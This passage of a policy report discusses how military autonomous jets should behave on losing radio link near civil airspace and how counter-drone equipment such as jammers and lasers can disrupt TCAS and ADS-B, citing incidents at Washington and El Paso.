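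The hardest case is a lost radio link. A controller needs the aircraft to behave predictably, such as by following a filed route at a fixed height to a known airfield. In combat, however, the Air Force wants the aircraft to continue its mission and be hard to predict. One solution is to lock out the combat software whenever the aircraft is outside a military range and let a conventional autopilot fly it. The FAA would then need evidence only about the autopilot and the lock, and would not have to examine classified tactics or decide whether a neural network is safe.

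The boundary would still need a buffer. At 480 knots, a jet crosses a five-mile buffer in about 38 seconds. In that time, an operator on the ground would have to notice that it was heading the wrong way, send a command and wait for it to turn. If the link had failed, the aircraft would have to turn back on its own.

### Counter-drone defences near airports

Equipment meant to stop hostile drones can interfere with civil aircraft. Jamming satellite navigation can remove the position data that ADS-B broadcasts. Radio signals meant to detect or disable drones can disturb TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. A laser or missile can hit the wrong target if its crew misidentifies an aircraft, as Patriot crews did in 2003.

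On 1 March 2025, only weeks after the collision, several crews approaching Washington's airport received TCAS warnings of aircraft that did not exist, and some broke off their landings. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone equipment nearby on the same radio band as TCAS, despite warnings from the FAA. Pilots must follow TCAS instructions over the controller's, so a false one can send an airliner towards real traffic.

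The House's February draft bill touched on this weakness. It told the people writing the new equipment rules to consider whether TCAS-type orders should require two independently verified sources of data. This requirement could prevent some false orders, but it could also block a real one if an aircraft's ADS-B was off, as the Army helicopter's was.

The FAA can also protect airliners by closing the airspace, but this is very disruptive. In February 2026 it abruptly halted flights around El Paso, Texas, then lifted the closure within hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed the closure to drones from a Mexican cartel, while press reports linked it to a dispute over the use of an anti-drone laser near the airport. If the press reports are right, the FAA grounded the city's flights because it could not be sure when or where another part of the government would fire the laser.

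US law requires the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA when its counter-drone work might affect aviation safety. That coordination should include testing whether the equipment interferes with TCAS and satellite navigation receivers before anyone uses it near an airport, and giving the airport's controllers a direct line to the people who can switch it off.
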